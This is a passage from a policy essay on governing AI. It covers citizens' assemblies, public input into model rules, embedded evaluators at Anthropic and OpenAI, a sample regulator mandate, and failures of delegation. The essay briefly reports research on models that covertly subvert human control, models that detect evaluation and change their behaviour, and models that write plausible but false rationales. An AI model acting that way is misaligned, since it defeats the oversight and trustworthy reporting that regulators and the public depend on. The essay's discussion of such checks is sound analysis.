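A global assembly would be in a weaker position than either, because there is no world parliament or electorate to adopt its recommendations. Landemore accepts this in her August essay, where she describes a global constitution for AI that would bind governments through reputation, without a court, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. But governments and companies control the research and the chips, so they would have to impose those penalties on each other.

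Her comparison also raises a problem of timing. The declaration gained its influence over decades, while Landemore warns that there may not be a few years to spare. Her answer is to work in three stages:

- AI models would question hundreds of millions of people and produce a first draft within months.
- People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft.

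The first stage is fast because AI companies already have the users, which also gives those companies the most control over this stage. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* adds that any automatic summary determines which opinions officials see, and proposes letting people trace a summary back to what they said and contest it. These safeguards would help, but the consultation would still reach only users of the product, leaving out people such as a call-centre worker who lost her job to a model and refuses to use one.

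An assembly's influence can still be useful. A politician who wants a slower pace could point to its verdict as evidence that voters would accept the drawbacks. In the PKU Financial Review interview *Hélène Landemore* (2026), Landemore said that the lack of political will worries her more than AI's challenges do. An assembly can hardly create that will, though it can make it easier to act on where it already exists.

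### Public input into a model's rules

AI companies can, without a treaty, consult people about how their models behave, and they have been trying to since 2023. In an early effort, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, surveyed about 1,000 Americans. Participants wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users, according to Tang in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

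Later that year Anthropic and the same group ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers kept the rules that drew support across opinion groups, trained a small model on them, and trained another on the rules Anthropic's staff had written. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias.

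The experiment showed that rules drawn from public input need not make a model worse, but it had only a slight effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which Landemore describes as the work of a small internal team, with advice from outside experts and the model itself.

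In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible model answers on contested subjects. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document already in use that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and declined or postponed others. It published the changes it rejected, which is better practice than most consultations follow, but the company still decided whether to adopt each change.

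#### Lepore's complaint and the companies' case

The historian Jill Lepore found that Anthropic's constitution lacked a public convention, which many political constitutions had. Massachusetts, for example, adopted a constitution in 1780 that an elected convention had drafted and town meetings had approved. Anthropic writes that no existing term was perfect, and that it uses "constitution" more in the sense of what makes up Claude's character than in the legal sense.

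That explanation answers the complaint about the word "constitution", but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about who wrote the rules. The more effective the rules are, the stronger that second complaint becomes. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) calls the constitutions of leading models very effective and suggests a People's AI Constitution Council to give the public a role in them.

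The companies have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision. They are responsible for what their products do and may need to correct a harmful rule within hours. A public vote could produce rules that contradict each other or that no engineer knows how to train a model to follow. Customers who dislike one company's rules can buy from another. When companies have consulted the public, people have mostly endorsed rules similar to those the staff had written, which suggests that the staff are not imposing unusual values on the public.

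The point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because employers in the hypothetical country choose the customer-service model, and a caller who dislikes it can switch only by changing her bank or phone company. The need for quick corrections is a better argument, but it applies only to individual rules. A company could fix those overnight and still hold a convention on its general principles every few years.

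### Sponsors, samples and voters

Whoever pays for a consultation usually decides what it is about. Meta asked people how chatbots should treat their data, but not who should own the chatbots. Parliament could similarly ask an assembly how callers should learn that they are talking to a machine, when the more important question is whether a machine should take the calls at all. Letting assembly members add their own questions would help. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, also wants any public agency that consults people about an AI contract to explain which of their concerns changed the contract.

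Small samples are another problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that deliberative groups have historically been limited to tens or hundreds of people. In a perfectly random assembly of 150, a 60% vote is consistent with national support of 52% to 68%. With Belgium's 60 members, the margin is about 12 points either way, so a narrow vote is very weak evidence of majority support in the country. A small assembly can also miss small minorities entirely. Customer-service workers are 0.5% of the hypothetical country's adults, and a random assembly of 150 has a 47% chance of including none of them. The organisers should at least call some as witnesses.

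Voters also cannot remove the members of an assembly. If parliament promised to enact whatever the assembly recommended, it would be delegating the decision just as much as if it had left it to engineers. The members would have a better claim to resemble the public, and no donors or careers to protect, but a worker who lost her job because of their recommendations could not vote them out. The Irish sequence avoids this problem because voters made the final choice.

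In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that many of these decisions do not need special democratic approval, that elected governments already have ways to regulate them, and that participation takes time and money that poorer people can least spare. He adds that a participating public may overlook serious moral problems, and that more participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would rather make existing agencies and executive bodies more democratic.

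He is right about most decisions. A software update does not justify convening 150 people, and a public that voted for cheaper calls could easily ignore the workers. His claim that participation is redundant is less convincing where no elected body has taken up the question, as with the distribution of AI's gains in the United States. Cost is also a poor objection to an occasional assembly on a large question. A $5 million assembly in the hypothetical country would cost about 0.4% of one year's gain from the customer-service model, and the weights it chose could apply to every later model.

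## Keeping experts answerable once they have been given a task

Specialists will apply the weights to each new model, no matter who chooses those weights. Voters cannot remove these specialists and can control them only through the terms on which they hold their power. Under Paul Tucker's design rules, the legislature specifies in law an agency's purpose, its powers and their limits, and how its members make decisions. The agency publishes the principles it will follow where the law leaves it a choice. It answers to the legislature in public, and everyone knows in advance who will decide in an emergency the law did not foresee.

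### Writing a mandate

The British government gives the Bank of England a target for inflation, currently 2%. Nine people vote on the interest rate, and the Bank publishes how each voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write the government an open letter explaining why. Anyone can monitor whether the Bank is meeting its target by looking up the inflation rate.

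Evaluators cannot directly observe whether a model meets a legal limit of 3% on its yearly chance of serious failure. They can only estimate that chance from tests. The estimate of 2% for the customer-service model came from four failures in 200 simulated years, but a model with a true rate of 4.5% would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Twenty failures in 1,000 simulated years would also give an estimate of 2%, but a model with a true rate above 2.9% would do that well less than one time in twenty. A mandate that specifies only the 3% limit lets the evaluator decide how much testing is enough.

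Cotra doubts that AI safety is ready for such exact objectives, partly because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that outsiders can verify or falsify. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, wants companies to start making such claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators check specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A legislature could require a seller to make such claims even if experts have not yet agreed on the best test.

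A mandate can also limit what experts may consider. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not weigh the cost of compliance when it sets national air-quality standards, because Congress had told the agency to protect health. States can consider cost later, when they choose how to meet the standards. The agency's scientists therefore do not have to weigh cleaner air against factory jobs.

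Administrative law, which governs public agencies, has long dealt with overseers who know less than the people they oversee. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that judges can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record, even if they cannot tell whether its decision was correct. In 1981, for example, the US highway safety agency dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, arguing that many people would detach the belts. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983 because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags, an omission the judges could notice without being engineers.

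American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. In 1977 an appeals court refused to enforce a rule on heating smoked fish because the Food and Drug Administration had not disclosed the research behind it or answered a comment that it would ruin the whitefish trade. These duties slow rulemaking, which is a serious drawback when AI models change every few months. An AI evaluator could change a test immediately and answer comments afterwards, as long as it had to withdraw any change it could not defend.

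### A specimen for the customer-service model

Suppose parliament has allowed customer-service models on condition that the yearly chance of serious failure stays below 3%. The regulator that evaluates them could receive the following mandate.

| Clause | Matter | Evaluator's power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether a model is below the 3% limit with 95% confidence, counting clear and probable failures in at least 1,000 simulated years | May decide |
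| 2 | Which tests to run, after publishing its operating principles | May decide |
| 3 | Whether to suspend a model for up to 90 days on new evidence of danger | May decide |
| 4 | Any change to the limit, the confidence level or the counting rule | Must refer to parliament |
| 5 | A suspension of more than 90 days | Must refer to parliament |
| 6 | A danger the law does not cover, such as a foreign government's power to switch the model off | Must refer to parliament |
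| 7 | Effects on wages, jobs, prices and profits | May not consider |
| 8 | Gifts of shares, promised investment and the progress of rival countries | May not consider |

Five members would vote on each decision and publish their reasons within a week, including any dissent. A compulsory fee on sellers would pay for the work. Members could not own shares in AI companies or work for a company they had assessed until two years after leaving. The mandate would lapse after three years unless parliament renewed it.

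The evaluator should still publish the borderline failures that Clause 1 leaves out, so parliament can see what its counting rule excludes. Workers could still give evidence about failures, even though Clause 7 keeps wages out of the safety decision. They hear the calls that go wrong and may notice a problem before any simulation reveals it.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two frontier companies have given outside evaluators access on terms that the companies negotiated themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, with company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

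Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions, although it could have vetoed METR's October review. It can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides what belongs in them. That power mattered in METR's first assessment under the closer access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

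Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make everyone less safe. But even with this disclosure, readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. It would be better to send the unredacted report to a public body that could keep it confidential.

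OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work differs considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would detect it.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and chooses its own priorities within that run.
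- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers to monitor and debug training.

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information and to delay publication, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

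Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. It sends its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also bring complaints to that committee. The committee has real power over the company, but it is part of OpenAI's own structure.

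Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The resemblance is mostly physical.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
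|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Anthropic | OpenAI, project by project | The law |
| Who pays | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies free tokens | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing | Mostly banks, through compulsory charges |
| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic may redact | OpenAI may request both | The law keeps most examination reports secret |
| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | OpenAI | Legislators and regulators |
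| Power over the company | None | None | Their agencies can issue orders and fines and remove managers |

The public seldom sees what bank examiners find, so evaluators who can publish give outsiders a better chance to judge both the company and the evaluators. But a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot end the examination. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He is right, although Anthropic would lose some public trust if it dismissed METR.

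*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders must be able to see what someone did, make them justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA as strong on all three for medical devices that use AI, since it can order recalls and withdraw approval, though this rating is one analyst's judgement. At Anthropic, METR provides much of the visibility but almost none of the power to impose consequences. It could find it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but it could not order the company to respond.

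Regulators with legal powers may not use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators. If governments give evaluators legal powers, they should also set deadlines for acting on the evaluators' findings.

### How delegation goes wrong

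| Failure | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| Capture by the regulated industry | Managers repeatedly side with companies against their own specialists |
| Shared careers and funding | Assessors move to the companies they assessed, or cannot work without their help |
| A task that spreads into distributional choices | A technical body starts to recommend changes to pay, taxes or pensions |
| A measure that replaces its goal | Results bunch just on the right side of the limit |
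| Politicians hiding behind experts | Ministers cite unpublished advice on questions that the experts did not answer |

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of the first failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees check much of the aircraft's compliance on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees doing this kind of work reported possible undue pressure. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and found cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request.

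Career prospects can influence experts' decisions in subtler ways. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them.

AI evaluators have tried to limit this danger. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier developers. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it probably needs the companies' access more than their money. It also relies on the companies for large amounts of free computing. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from assessing Anthropic. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI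 considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which makes it harder to regard OpenAI as just another company under assessment.

In August 2011, the European Central Bank extended its work well into distributional politics. As markets turned against Italy's debt, the bank's president and his chosen successor wrote privately to the Italian prime minister, calling for changes to pensions and easier dismissal of workers, and suggesting that he consider cutting public employees' pay. The bank then began buying Italian bonds. It could argue that Italy's finances threatened its mission, but Italian voters had never asked it to choose who should bear the cost of the crisis.

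Targets also tempt people to improve the figures instead of the service. England once required ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services had "corrected" their times, and that recorded arrivals clustered just below the limit. Thresholds for AI invite similar behaviour. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. That is no evidence of bad faith, because the estimate was uncertain and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But, as METR suggested, readers worried about the acceleration would have learned more from "roughly two" than from being told that it was below two.

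In early 2020, British ministers often said they were "following the science" on Covid. Their scientific advisers could estimate how a lockdown would affect infections, but it was not their job to decide how much lost income or schooling was acceptable. The government first published the minutes of the advisers' meetings in late May, two months after the first lockdown began. Until then, the public could not easily tell which choices belonged to the scientists and which to the ministers.

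#### When only insiders know enough

Strict rules against conflicts of interest could leave nobody competent to do the work. Few people know how frontier models are trained, and most of them have worked with or for the companies that build them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and an evaluator who stays independent of the company could easily miss them.

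This is a good argument for letting insiders collect and interpret the evidence, but a weaker one for letting them choose the limits or be the only people who check each other's work. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress still let company employees act for the FAA, because the agency could not replace them all. But it gave the FAA a say over who those employees are, and provided for fines against managers who interfere with them. OpenAI, by contrast, still approves the people who come to assess it.

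Evaluators have also been open about how little authority they have. According to an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight". A government that treats METR's reports as official inspections would be relying on an assurance METR did not give.

### Handing governance to AI systems

The evaluator's staff will use AI for much of their work and will be tempted to let it make some decisions. Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, compares handing decisions to AI with giving power to an agency. In both cases, the overseer may have less information than the agency or AI doing the work, and the work may drift from its intended purpose.

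Caputo thinks people could hand technical tasks to AI under clear guidance. An AI system could propose the thresholds at which a developer must run a full evaluation. It could also divide a limited budget for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject each threshold, and people would approve any huge shift in the budget. He suggests that only people, or AI under close human instruction, should design critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous weapons.

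His two remarks about thresholds are in tension, but both can hold if the thresholds serve different purposes. A threshold for more testing is mostly a technical matter, since the main downside of setting it too low is wasted work. The 3% limit on serious failure is a choice about how much harm to risk, so an AI system may calculate the limit's consequences but should not set the limit.

The real reasons for a decision are harder to obtain. American courts require an agency to defend a decision with the reasons it had at the time, and reject reasons its lawyers think of later, even if they are better. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision, whether or not it reached the decision that way. Caputo hopes that monitoring a model's written reasoning and studying its internal workings could eventually reveal more about how it makes decisions than people can learn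 about an official's motives. That may happen, but Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

People can still check an AI system's decisions. Suppose a system classifies 400 simulated failures a month and gets 20 of them wrong. An official who rechecks 50 at random has about a 94% chance of including at least one of the errors. She must be able to recognise the error, so the agency must keep some staff who can do the work without the AI. She also needs enough time, because she cannot properly review 400 classifications in an afternoon.

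Caputo would require AI systems that help make rules to take public comments into account and respond to them rationally. For the customer-service evaluator, a system could sort thousands of comments and draft replies. The five members would still have to sign the decision, because parliament can question and dismiss them but can't meaningfully hold a model responsible.

### Power that experts hold for a limited time

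Experts should sometimes act before a legislature has decided. The case is strongest when the danger could do lasting harm within weeks, the legislature would need months to decide, and the experts' action is easy to reverse. Suspending a model usually meets these conditions, while permanently banning a line of research does not.

For the customer-service model, suppose new evidence suggests that the yearly chance of a $20 billion failure may be 20% instead of 2%. Over three months the expected loss would be $1 billion if the evidence is right and $100 million if it is wrong. A three-month suspension costs $300 million in lost output. If *q* is the probability that the evidence is right, suspending the model pays when

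1,000*q* + 100(1 − *q*) > 300

in millions of dollars, or when *q* is above about 22%. The evaluator should therefore act on evidence that is more likely wrong than right. Parliament can write that standard into the law, so that nobody later accuses the members of panicking when an alarm turns out to be false.

Whether a legislature can take back power it has delegated depends largely on what happens if it does nothing. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end one by a vote of both houses, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made such votes ineffective without the president's signature. Congress now needs two-thirds majorities in both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

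British law lets the government take monetary policy back from the Bank of England's experts in extreme economic circumstances and give the Bank orders. An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and even an approved order lapses after three months.

An automatic end date can also be dangerous, because oversight can lapse when legislators run out of time to renew it. In July 2023, Congress missed the deadline to renew a programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorism. Federal inspectors lost their authority over the plants, although nobody had shown that the plants were safe.

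The hypothetical country can reduce both dangers by guaranteeing a vote. The evaluator would publish its evidence within a week of suspending the model, and parliament would have to vote by day 60 on extending the suspension. If parliament voted against an extension, the model would return to use on day 90, or sooner if the evaluator withdrew the suspension. The evaluator could not suspend the model for another 90 days on the same evidence. Parliament should also have to vote on renewing the three-year mandate at least six months before it expires, while the evaluator still has the power to act.
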